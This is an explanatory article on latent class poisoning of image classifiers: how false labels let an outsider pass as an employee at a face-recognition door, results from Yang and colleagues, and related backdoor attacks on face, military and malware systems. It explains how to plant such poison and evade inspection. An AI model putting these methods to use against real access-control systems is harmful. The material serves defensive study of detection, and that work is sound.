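# Latent class poisoning attacks and their detection after training

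## Classifiers, labels and poisoned training data

A company wants a camera that opens the front door for its staff. It collects photographs of each employee, labels them with the employee's name, and trains a program to match faces to names. Somebody with access to the files adds a few hundred photographs of an outsider and labels them as Ben, one of the employees. The finished camera still recognises Ben and his colleagues, but it also labels the outsider as Ben and opens the door for him.

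A latent class attack poisons training data by labeling examples of a class outside the model's declared set (the latent class) as a class inside it (the target class), so that the model learns the latent class as part of the target class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis named the attack in June 2026 in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They tested it on image classifiers, along with LC-CSO, a detector that works without the training data.

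### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns each input to one of K fixed categories, called the known classes. For a door camera with three employees, Ana, Ben and Chloe, K is 3. Developers train a neural network to classify inputs by running labelled examples through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the labels. Only the labels define the right answers, so a false label affects training in the same way as a true one. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) describe how, when an attacker controls only the data, training minimises the same loss as before, summed over the clean and poisoned examples together.

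A plain classifier computes one score per known class and picks the class with the highest score. It has no output for "none of these", so a face classifier whose classes are Ana, Ben and Chloe will assign one of those names to a stranger's face, a dog or a blank wall.

The computation has two stages, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart. The feature extractor, written S_a, turns the image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has picked up from the image. The head, written S_b, turns the feature vector into K scores, one for each known class. These raw scores are the logits. For an input x the whole classifier is

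f(x) = S_b(S_a(x)).

Training compares only the classifier's final output with the label, so two inputs with the same label need not have similar feature vectors. The classifier can therefore give the outsider and Ben the same name even if their feature vectors, computed one stage earlier, are quite different.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so developers usually convert them into shares that add up to 1. The conversion, called softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. If a photograph produces logits of 4 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 1 for Chloe, the three powers are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71. The shares are then 84.4% for Ana, 11.4% for Ben and 4.2% for Chloe.

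The shares depend only on the gaps between the logits, not on their level. Subtracting 10 from all three logits, which makes them −6, −8 and −9, leaves the shares unchanged. People read the top share as the model's confidence, but a share of 84.4% means only that Ana scored well above Ben and Chloe. It doesn't guarantee that the person at the door is Ana, or is on the staff at all.

Feature vectors need a different comparison, one that shows whether two inputs resemble each other inside the network. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The vectors point in almost the same direction. Doubling the first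 vector to (6, 8) leaves the similarity unchanged. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. These vectors are at right angles, or orthogonal, which is where the detector's name comes from. The same calculation applies to real feature vectors, which have far more than two entries.

### Ways to poison a training set

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, defines poisoning as an attack on a model during its training and dates the first known case to 2006. Some of these attacks, called availability poisoning, aim only to make the model worse. For instance, researchers attacked a spam filter by training it on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail too. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all kinds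 of input, so anyone who monitors accuracy will usually notice.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training images and labels them as the target class. The network learns to associate the trigger with the target class, and later assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. Its performance on ordinary images doesn't change. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of held-out images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class.

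Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compare random wrong labels with a backdoor on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images and poisoned up to 20% of them. When a fifth of the images had random wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. The backdoor added a white square, three pixels by three, to the bottom right corner of an image and changed its label to 0. With a fifth of the images altered this way, accuracy was almost unchanged at 89.80%, but the model classified 98.84% of test images with the square as 0. Accuracy can be an unreliable sign of poisoning even when the attack is crude, since the same random wrong labels cost a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, less than one percentage point. The study is small,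 with one random seed and no deep networks.

An attacker can also leave the images unchanged and falsify only the labels. This category is defined by its method, while the other two are defined by their effects, so it overlaps with them somewhat. Khan and Abusaqer's random label flips, for example, only lowered accuracy. But false labels can also serve a narrow aim. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an attacker who controls the labels simply inserts several examples with the label of his choice, and the model learns the wrong label for similar inputs.

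The latent class attack also puts false labels in the training data. A mislabelled handwritten 7 has to compete with hundreds of correctly labelled 7s, but the door camera's training set contains no correctly labelled photographs of the outsider, because his name is not on the list. Nothing in the data therefore contradicts the false label. The outsider's face is also enough for the attack to work when he arrives, without a separate trigger.

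*SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, rates clean-label attacks, which alter the example but leave its label correct, as stealthier than attacks that use false labels, because an inspection would expose a flipped label immediately. At web scale, though, nobody inspects every example. *SAGE* cites a calculation by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of images indexed from the web, by buying expired domains. That is 40,000 images if the collection holds the 400 million its name suggests.

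### A model without its data

People who run a model often can't inspect its training data because they don't have it. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) give two examples in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, the backdoor paper on which LC-CSO is based. In one, a government agency buys a trained model with no right to see the training set. In the other, a small company fine-tunes a large pre-trained model, which means training it somewhat further for the company's own customers. The company may know exactly what data it added but not what the model was trained on before. Guo and colleagues add the example of a customer who lacks the resources to train a network and pays an outside firm to do it.

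*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing trained models. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025 the share was about 39%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 152,246 models from the same site, made up of those with at least one "like" from a user and the older models they derive from. It linked 39,942 of them, roughly a quarter, to an identifiable training dataset. Even when a dataset is named, users can't tell from the name which examples the developer kept or who checked the labels.

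Training data is harder to examine for large general-purpose models. Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of language models in *What Carries Forward?*, including 27 entries whose developers had released the weights (the network's trained numbers) but little of the development material. None of the 27 met the audit's criterion for replicating the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies, and eight of them scored zero on a group of five indicators that cover the size and make-up of the training data and outside access to it.

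Many of the models that people now download and build on come without their training data. A firm that commissions a small image classifier could write access to the training photographs into the contract, however, and perhaps some do.

In what researchers call the post-training setting, the defender has only the finished model and a small reference set of clean, labelled examples of the known classes, which he has collected himself. He has to decide from these whether somebody poisoned the training data, and would also like to learn which class was the target.

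Measuring a model's accuracy on labelled examples doesn't reveal this attack. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test examples. If the company tests its camera on 100 new photographs each of Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the camera gets 285 of the 300 right, its accuracy is 95%. The outsider appears in none of these photographs, so the accuracy is the same whether the camera always labels him Ben or never does. On one of the two datasets used by Yang and colleagues, attacked models were almost as accurate as clean ones, averaging 93.0% against 93.5%.

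A bigger test set of the same kind would not help. Photographs of strangers might, but the company doesn't know which stranger to photograph. The results would also be ambiguous, because even an unpoisoned camera with three names on its list gives every stranger one of those names. Labelling a passer-by as Ben is therefore only weak evidence of poisoning. A defender can still search the network itself for traces of a class that shouldn't be there.

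### How to score a detector

To test such a search, researchers need to know which models were attacked, so they train both attacked and clean models themselves on public image datasets. CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small images in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, deer, frogs and ships. Tiny-ImageNet has more classes, of which Yang and colleagues used ten.

A detector typically gives each model a suspicion score. The usual measure of how well these scores separate attacked models from clean ones is ROC AUC. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of attacked models the detector catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, at each alarm threshold. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

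A detector might give three attacked models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one attacked and one clean model. The attacked models at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than both clean ones, which gives four correctly ordered pairs. The attacked model at 0.4 scores higher than the clean one at 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.5, which adds one more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and random guessing about 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score clean models higher than attacked ones.

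The ROC AUC of 0.83 describes how well the detector ranks the models and doesn't depend on a threshold, but a buyer with a single model to check has to pick a threshold. At 0.6, this detector catches two of the three attacked models and flags no clean one. At 0.3, it catches all three but also flags one of the two clean models.

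## How a latent class attack is made and how often it succeeds

The known classes are numbered 1 to K, ℓ is the latent class, and t is the number of the target class. In the door camera example, Ana is class 1, Ben is class 2 and Chloe is class 3. The outsider is ℓ, and the target is Ben, so t = 2.

The clean part of the training data, D_clean, is a set of pairs (x, y), in which x is an image and y is its true class, a number from 1 to K. The poisoned part, D_poison, is a set of pairs (x, t), in which every x is an image of class ℓ. The developer trains on the union of the two:

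D_train = D_clean ∪ D_poison.

Every label in this set is a number from 1 to K. Because ℓ has no label of its own, the trained model has the same K outputs it would have without the attack.

The poisoning rate compares the sizes of the two parts. With |D| standing for the number of examples in a set D,

poisoning rate = |D_poison| / |D_clean|.

To measure success, researchers keep some images of the latent class out of training and count how many of them the model f assigns to the target:

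ASR = (held-out images of ℓ for which f(x) = t) / (all held-out images of ℓ).

If the camera were shown 50 photographs of the outsider that weren't in its training data and labelled 45 of them as Ben, the attack success rate would be 90%. A photograph labelled as Chloe would count as a failure, because Chloe isn't the target. The test photographs have to be new because a network can memorise individual training photographs, and that would be of little use to an outsider who turns up in different clothes and light.

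The same kind of error also happens by accident. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) gives the example of a dataset built with a search engine. A dog among the cats is closed-set noise if the dataset has a class for dogs, while a leopard among the cats is open-set noise if there is no class for leopards. A latent class attack is open-set noise that an attacker adds on purpose. A careless search would probably bring in images from many outside classes, but the attacker takes all the examples from one class and gives them the same label, which makes a much more regular pattern for the network to learn.

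### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to get examples of the latent class into the training data under the target's label. To do that, he needs suitable images and access to the training files or to a source from which the developer collects them. He also needs the developer not to check the images closely, since anyone who opened the folder of Ben's photographs would see two different men.

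The attacker doesn't need most of the other things that attacks on neural networks usually require. His images can be ordinary, unaltered photographs. He doesn't have to know which network the developer will train, because false labels affect any network that fits its training data. He doesn't change the training program or the clean examples. He also has nothing to do once the model is in use, because the outsider needs no trigger.

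A latent class attack is less flexible than a backdoor. It works only for members of the latent class, which the attacker has to choose before training begins, while someone who plants a backdoor can decide later who carries the trigger.

### The experiment

Yang and colleagues needed latent classes with many images, so they made them by removing classes from a public dataset's label list. For each attacked model, they chose one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, such as cat, as the latent class and treated the other nine as known. They then labelled the cat training images as one of the known classes, the target, such as dog. They trained one model for each of the 90 ordered pairs of latent and target classes, then did the same with ten classes from Tiny-ImageNet, for another 90 attacked models.

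For comparison, they trained ten clean models per dataset, each on nine classes, without any images of the tenth. The networks were ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-34 for Tiny-ImageNet, widely used image classifiers with 18 and 34 layers.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet (ten classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| Attack success rate | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy of attacked models | 93.0% | 72.6% |
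| Accuracy of clean models | 93.5% | 74.0% |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images of each class, according to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), a paper on removing data from trained models. On average, an attacked model therefore labelled 934 of the 1,000 test images of its latent class as the target class and spread the other 66 over the remaining eight classes. The known classes together have 9,000 test images, so the drop in accuracy from 93.5% to 93.0% means 45 more mistakes.

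The attack succeeded less often on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but clean models were also less accurate on Tiny-ImageNet. On both datasets, the attacked models recognised the latent class about as well as clean models recognised their own classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the clean models' accuracy was 74.0% and the ASR was 77.2%. On CIFAR-10, the two figures were 93.4% and 93.5%.

This is to be expected, because when all the training images of cats carry the label "dog", the attacked model gets the same ten sets of images as an ordinary ten-class model, except that two of the sets share a label. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025), ordinary ten-class ResNet-18 models, trained on CIFAR-10 for another purpose, recognised a class 94.4% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. The attack's 93.4% is close to that, although the two groups of researchers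 won't have trained their networks in quite the same way. The attacked model's task is also easier in one respect, because mistaking a cat for a dog, which is an error for an ordinary model, counts as a success for an attack from cat to dog.

Yang and colleagues report only the average ASR for each dataset, not the results for individual pairs, so some attacks may have been much less successful than others. The averages do limit how many attacks could have had an ASR of 50% or less. On CIFAR-10, the 90 attacks fell short of 100% by an average of 6.6 points, or 594 points in total. Each attack with an ASR of 50% or less accounts for at least 50 of those points, so there were at most 11. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the average ASR was 77.2%, the total shortfall was 2,052 points, so there could have been as many as 41. The true numbers may be far lower, or zero.

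### How large the dose was

Yang and colleagues got these results by relabelling every training image of the latent class, which is a very large amount of poisoned data. They don't state the amount, but it can be calculated from the make-up of the datasets.

On CIFAR-10, nine known classes with 5,000 images each make 45,000 clean examples, and the latent class adds 5,000 poisoned ones. The poisoning rate is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, 5,000 / 45,000, or 11.1%. Within the target class, however, half of the labels are false, because 5,000 of the images with that label are genuine members and the other 5,000 come from the latent class.

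Tiny-ImageNet normally has 500 training images per class, so nine known classes provide 4,500 clean images. The latent class adds 500 poisoned ones. As before, the poisoning rate is 11.1% of the clean images, and half of the images labeled as the target class actually belong to the latent class.

The two rates agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the images. Suppose there are K known classes with n images each, and the attacker adds n images of the latent class. Then

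poisoning rate = n / (K × n) = 1/K,

which is 1/9 in both experiments. A door camera with 300 photographs each of Ana, Ben and Chloe, plus 300 of the outsider under Ben's name, would have a poisoning rate of 33.3%. In a system with 1,000 employees the same 300 photographs would make a rate of 0.1%. Half of the photographs labelled as Ben would show the outsider in both cases. A low poisoning rate can therefore hide a heavy dose, at least as far as the target class is concerned.

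Poisoning rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers divide by different quantities. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) covers attacks on one group within the data and defines the rate relative to the size of that group. If the group has m members and the rate is α, the attacker adds αm poisoned examples. This rate is undefined for a latent class because the clean data contains no members of the class, so m is zero.

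The ASR figures may not apply to smaller doses. A CIFAR-10 network that failed to learn the latent class would misclassify up to 5,000 of its 50,000 training examples, an error far too large for training to leave uncorrected. With only 50 mislabelled images, the pressure to learn them would be much weaker, and the network would have fewer examples to learn the class's appearance from. But the data would still contain nothing to contradict the false label. Yang and colleagues report no results for smaller doses, so it's unknown where between 50 and 5,000 images the attack would start to fail on these datasets.

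The full dose would be a problem for a real attacker because anyone who looks at the data can easily spot it. If half of the images labelled "dog" are cats, a person who opens ten of them at random has about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing only dogs. If there were only 50 cats among 5,000 dogs, the same check would miss the cats about 90% of the time. The dose in the experiment suits an attacker whose victim never opens the files or has only the finished model.

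### What a clean model does with the latent class

A clean model would also have put some of the images behind the 93.4% success rate in the target class. A model trained without cats still has to give cat images some label, and it may well label most of them as dogs. An attack from cat to dog would then have a high success rate even without poisoning.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) studies models that many participants train jointly, each on their own data. In the attacks it covers, some participants relabel one known class as another, such as airplanes as birds. As a control, the paper defines a baseline misclassification count, which is the number of test images of the first class that an unattacked model puts in the second. This baseline will usually be small in that setting, because a model trained on thousands of correctly labelled airplanes shouldn't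 call many of them birds. It can be much larger for a latent class, because a clean model has never seen that class under any label.

For a latent class ℓ and a target t, write b(ℓ, t) for the share of held-out images of ℓ that a clean model assigns to t. The effect of the attack is then

effect = ASR − b(ℓ, t).

Yang and colleagues don't report b for any pair, although they had already trained suitable models. Each of their ten clean models was trained without one class, and they removed that class from the model's test too. If they had instead run the missing class's 1,000 test images through the model, they would have had the baselines for all nine targets.

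Arithmetic gives the average baseline, but not the baseline for each pair. A clean model trained without cats gives every cat one of nine labels, so the nine shares add up to 100% and average 11.1%, however unevenly the model distributes the cats. The same holds for every other latent class, and the experiment covers all 90 pairs, so the overall average baseline is also 11.1%. Subtracting it from the average success rate leaves an effect of 82.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 66.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet, so on average the poisoning accounts for most of the success rate.

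The baseline for any single pair could take almost any value. The best evidence on this comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers judge unlearning methods against a model retrained from scratch without that data. When the data is a whole class of CIFAR-10, the retrained model is a clean nine-class model, the kind used to measure the baseline.

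Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 without automobile images and found that it tended to classify automobiles as trucks. When they repeated this with each of the other classes, the images of the missing class were also mostly assigned to a few similar classes. They attributed this to the resemblance between the classes, not to the type of network. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) used a different network, VGG11, and left out cats. The retrained model classified many cat images as dogs.

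Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also report a percentage, but it measures something slightly different from b. They trained a second, very simple classifier to distinguish trucks from the other known classes using only the first model's logit for truck. It classified 90.1% of the automobile images as trucks. The first model itself may label a smaller share as trucks, because an automobile can have a truck-like logit and still score higher for another class.

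*Deep Unlearning* lists how often its original VGG11, which had trained on all ten classes, confused cats with each of the other classes. The rate was 8.0% for dog, 3.1% for bird, 2.0% for frog, 1.9% for deer and lowest for automobile, at 0.2%. All nine rates add up to 17.7%. As a rough estimate, if a model without a cat class distributed all cats in the same proportions, it would label about 45% of them as dogs (8.0 / 17.7) and about 1% as automobiles.

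The 45% is probably too low. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested this kind of rescaling on the automobile and frog classes by setting the missing class's probability to zero and scaling up the rest. The retrained models favoured the most similar classes considerably more than the rescaled probabilities did.

Suppose attacks from cat to dog and from cat to automobile both had an ASR of 93.4%. With baselines of 45% and 1%, the first attack would have changed the label of about 48 cats in every 100, and the second about 92. The second attack would therefore have changed the model's behaviour almost twice as much, despite having the same ASR.

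Pairs as close as cat and dog are rare among the 90. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) arranges the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, from least to most similar: frog and horse, bird and ship, airplane and deer, automobile and truck, and cat and dog. In its tests, which deliberately confused one pair at a time, models mixed up many more images when the pair was similar. To take another invented number, suppose the four ordered pairs from the two most similar couples each had a baseline of 60%. The other 86 would then have to average about 9% to keep the overall average at 11.1%. The correction is probably modest for most pairs.

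An attacker outside a laboratory wouldn't pick his pair at random, though. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes a label-flipping attack that targets the class whose centre is closest to the victim class in feature space, because the network is expected to learn that false label more easily. An outsider using this method would have himself labelled as the employee he most resembles. His success rate might be excellent, but a camera running an unpoisoned model would already have mistaken him for that employee some of the time.

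## Access control and friend-or-foe systems as targets

Yang and colleagues suggest that a latent class attack could let an intruder past an access control system or let a new kind of "foe" pass for a "friend". They tested neither use, and ran their experiments only on the two public image collections. The evidence that such systems are vulnerable comes from older work on related attacks, most of which rely on a trigger.

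### Face classifiers with a fixed list of names

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the closest match to the door camera example. A company replaces its badges with face recognition, and an insider adds a few photographs to the training set so that the system identifies him as an employee who can enter most of the rooms. He knows nothing about the network or the rest of the training data.

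In one version of the attack, the insider chooses a photograph of himself, called the key. He makes a few copies, adds random noise to each, and labels them as photographs of the employee. The noise changes each pixel value by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the copies look the same to a person. When he later stands at the door, the camera takes a picture that differs slightly from the key. Chen and colleagues simulated this difference with more noisy copies of the key.

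The experiment used about 600,000 stills from YouTube videos of 1,283 people, and a nine-layer network with one output for each person. Each of the ten trials paired a random key photograph with a random target person and added five noisy copies of the key, labelled as the target, to the training data. In every trial, the trained network classified the key and all 20 new noisy copies of it as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

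The system also had an acceptance threshold, as security systems often do. It treated an answer as "not sure" unless the top softmax share was above 0.85. The photograph in the earlier softmax example, with 84.4% for Ana, would have fallen just short. The noisy copies scored close to 1, so the threshold did not stop the attack.

Five images out of 600,000 is a poisoning rate below 0.001%, but their share of the target class is more informative. The average person in the dataset had about 470 images, so five false ones would make up about 1% of the target's images. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, half of the target class was poisoned. So few extra images are also hard to find. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of images per person already varied widely, so counting images wouldn't expose the extra ones. They also tried discarding the 5% of images that differed most from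 the average image, but this removed none of the poisoned copies.

These results don't show that five photographs would be enough for a latent class attack, partly because the person in the key photograph may not have been an outsider. Chen and colleagues took the keys from the same YouTube collection. In their example, they labelled a photograph of Kevin Satterfield as Louisa Baileche. They kept separate images for making the poison but don't say that they removed the key person from the list of known people, so Satterfield may well have had his own label and many correctly labelled photographs in the training data.

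A later test partly settles this by showing that an outsider's photograph can work as a key. Five friends of the researchers, who presumably weren't in the YouTube collection, posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses from five angles each, which gave 50 photographs. Any of the 50 worked as a key, again with five noisy copies and a success rate of 100%.

Chen and colleagues report the test with their friends as a repeat of the first one, so the network still had to recognise only a noisy copy of a photograph it had trained on. The noise changed each pixel by at most 5 in 255, or about 2% of the pixel range. A new photograph of the same man a month later, with a beard, in evening light and with his head turned, would differ far more. When Chen and colleagues tried other images in place of the key, the network classified none of them as the target, so it had apparently learned to recognise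 one photograph rather than a face.

A different attack was tested on new photographs, with glasses as the trigger. Each of five friends tried to pass for the target after the model had been trained on photographs of the other four wearing the glasses, labelled with the target's name. With sunglasses, two of the five succeeded in every photograph after 40 poisoned images, while the other three still failed in some photographs after 200. This is a harder test than an outsider would have to pass, because the person was new to the model as well as the angle. Still, it suggests that success with noisy copies is weak evidence of success in front of a real camera.

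The attack with noisy copies also worked on a face-recognition network pretrained on clean data. Chen and colleagues trained only its last layer on the poisoned set, and five copies again gave a 100% attack success rate. A company that buys a clean face model and adds its own employees is therefore still exposed, at least to this narrow attack.

### Systems that compare faces

A classifier with one output per employee is inconvenient for controlling a door, because the company has to retrain it whenever somebody joins. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the alternative of comparing feature vectors, which are usually called embeddings in face recognition.

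Ben first enrols, which means that he stands in front of the camera and the system stores a photograph of him, e, as his template. When somebody later claims to be Ben, the system takes a new photograph, x, and accepts the claim if the two embeddings are similar enough. With cosine similarity and a threshold τ, the rule is

accept if cos(S_a(x), S_a(e)) ≥ τ.

*From Detection to Correction* (2025), on backdoors in face recognition, distinguishes verification from identification. In verification, the system compares a new face with one person's stored images, as a phone does with its owner's. In identification, it searches a database of many people.

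A latent class attack on a face recognition system for access control is difficult because the people in the training data usually aren't the people who enrol. The developer may have trained the network on thousands of celebrities before the company using it existed. An outsider who added his photographs to that data would have to label them with a celebrity's name, which would let him in only if that celebrity were enrolled at the company.

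If the company does train the network on its own staff, the outsider can use Ben's name, but the result is still uncertain because a shared label doesn't guarantee similar feature vectors. Some face recognition training methods are designed to pull each person's embeddings together, which would help the outsider. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this.

Tampering with the enrolment would be simpler. An insider who can replace Ben's template with a photograph of the outsider doesn't have to poison any training data. The network would be clean, so no inspection of it would reveal the change.

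Voice recognition has the same difficulty. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) notes that a verification system must handle speakers who were not in its training data, which complicates a backdoor attack. An earlier attack sorted the training speakers into groups with similar voices and gave each group its own trigger. With up to 25 groups, an attacker might need 25 attempts, more than most systems would allow.

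An attacker with more control over training does not have to choose a victim. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) trained a network to accept one person's face as a match for anybody's. The network takes two photographs, subtracts one's feature vector from the other's, and uses the differences to estimate the probability that they show the same person. In a small share of the training pairs, Guo and colleagues replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same person".

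Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn. They used ten photographs of him for training and three new ones for testing, taken with different cameras, in different light and from different angles. They tried the test photographs against all 5,749 people in LFW, a public collection, and for one attacker also against the 1,595 people in YTF, which comes from YouTube videos. None of these people had been in the training data. The table gives the share of people the attacker could impersonate, with ranges covering the different photographs and attackers.

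| Share of poisoned pairs | LFW, one try | LFW, three tries | YTF, one try | YTF, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 2.6–3.2% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% | 68–83% | 90.3% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% | 90–98% | 99.2% |
| 3% | 85–98% | 99% | 91–99% | 99.5% |

With 1% of the pairs poisoned, the success rate passed 90% only on YTF and only with three tries. The lowest rates on LFW, 56% with 1% poisoned and 85% with 3%, came from a photograph of the attacker's face from the side. Most of his training photographs were frontal, and Guo and colleagues suggest making them more varied.

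These results are better evidence than those from the noisy copies that a network can learn a false rule about a whole person, because the attacker's own face triggered the rule in photographs the network had never seen. The first row of the table also gives a baseline, which the latent class experiments lack. An unpoisoned network accepted the same photographs only 1% to 3% of the time in a single try, so the poisoning accounts for nearly all of the success.

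The attack needs much more access, though. Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker runs the whole training process, as an outside firm might. The training set contained about 20 million pairs, so 1% is about 200,000, all made from the same ten photographs. If an attacker only added ten photographs to Ben's folder, those photographs would form "same person" pairs with Ben's and nobody else's.

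Li and colleagues proposed an attack that needs no access to the training files. LED lamps in the room where people enrol flicker too fast for the eye to notice but leave coloured stripes in a phone camera's picture. The victim's stored photograph then contains the stripes, and the attacker later stands under similar light to be accepted as the victim. The attack succeeded within three tries up to 88% of the time in simulation and up to 40% with real lamps and phones. The stripes are a trigger, so the result supports the threat of a latent class attack only indirectly, but it does show that attackers can target enrolment itself.

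*Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) studies the opposite attack, which makes a face system reject comparisons it would otherwise accept. This would lock Ben out of the building, or let a wanted man walk unrecognized past a camera used to search for him.

### Who could poison a door camera

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that attacks through the training data are far from feasible, because attackers often know nothing about the system. But the insider imagined by Chen and colleagues needed only a way to add files, not any knowledge of the network. They think compromising one member of the team that collects the photographs is enough, while Li and colleagues expect database security to make the attack difficult even for an insider.

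Each view is reasonable for some companies. Employees can't change the training data if their firm buys a finished face model from a large supplier, but if the firm trains a small classifier on staff photographs kept in a shared folder, anyone who can write to the folder can tamper with the photographs. An outside service that trains the model can also poison it, as Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues point out in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022).

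An insider with that much access might be able to add the outsider to the system as a new employee, but an audit could find the extra name on the staff list. A latent class attack doesn't change the list, and the door's log records the outsider's entry as Ben's.

The harm from wrongly accepting someone as Ben depends on what Ben can access. Zelenkova and colleagues mention bank details, health records and trade secrets. Ben would also be the first person suspected of any misuse.

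Requiring a badge or PIN as well as a face match would stop an outsider who has neither. Other common checks, such as a staffed desk, help less than one might expect. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) notes that an attacker may be unable to alter the camera's input at a staffed desk, but that the system is still vulnerable to poisoned training data. A guard would stop a man in a strange mask or with a sticker on his forehead, but the outsider looks like any other visitor. To catch him, the guard would have to compare his face with a photograph of Ben.

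Many face systems also have a spoofing detector, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera and not a printed photograph or a screen. The detector wouldn't stop the outsider, because he is a live person showing his own face. The detector can also be a target. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) proposes a way to poison the training data of spoofing detectors so that they miss particular fakes.

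### Vehicles and aircraft

A military classifier might have a list of vehicle and aircraft types, some friendly and some hostile. The latent class would be a type that isn't on the list, such as a new enemy drone, whose pictures enter the training data labeled as a friendly type.

The closest work on military systems concerns attacks other than latent class poisoning. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants military jets classified as airliners when they carry a small magenta patch, which acts as the trigger. Jets without the patch would still be classified as military jets. The example illustrates how poisoning works and is not a test of a real system.

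*AutoDetect* (2025) covers military object detectors, which locate and name objects in an image. It argues that an attacker probably could not add hidden noise to military training images, because strict security protects both the data and the cameras, and that visible patches on objects are more plausible. The same security would make it hard for an outsider to plant false labels.

The people who label the images could still mistake the new drone for a friendly one, because none of them has seen it before and the two may look alike from a distance. An enemy could encourage the error by designing or painting the drone to look similar. One mistaken analyst probably wouldn't mislabel enough images to matter, but a wrong entry in the team's reference guide might affect every analyst's labels.

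If a poisoned classifier labeled a hostile aircraft as friendly, the aircraft could get close to the people it threatens before anyone reacted. A coded radio challenge could provide a second check, since military aircraft commonly carry transponders that answer one and an enemy drone shouldn't have the code. A commander could require both a correct reply and a friendly classification before treating an aircraft as friendly. A missing reply doesn't prove that the aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed.

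### Malware

Research on malware provides more evidence. A malware detector typically classifies programs as benign or malicious. Analysts also group malicious programs into families whose members share code or behaviour. A new family whose members are labelled benign in the training data corresponds to the outsider.

A new malware family with a false label isn't an exact match for a latent class, because "malicious" is a known class and the data contains thousands of other malicious programs with the right label. If the new family resembles them, they are evidence against the false label, just as correctly labelled 7s would be evidence against a mislabelled 7. The less the new family resembles known malware, the closer the case comes to a true latent class. A classifier that names the malware family is a better fit than one that only separates malicious programs from benign ones, since a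 new family isn't among its classes.

*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, describes an attack by Sasaki and colleagues with much the same goal as a latent class attack. They tried to make a detector accept every member of one chosen malware family as harmless, without a trigger. They used an optimisation algorithm to construct artificial poison examples directly as lists of the detector's input features, whereas a latent class attack simply relabels genuine members of the family.

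The survey considers such an attack fairly easy to notice if the defender tests the detector on each family separately. But the defender can't test it on a family that nobody has identified yet, for the same reason that the owner of the door camera can't test the camera on the outsider.

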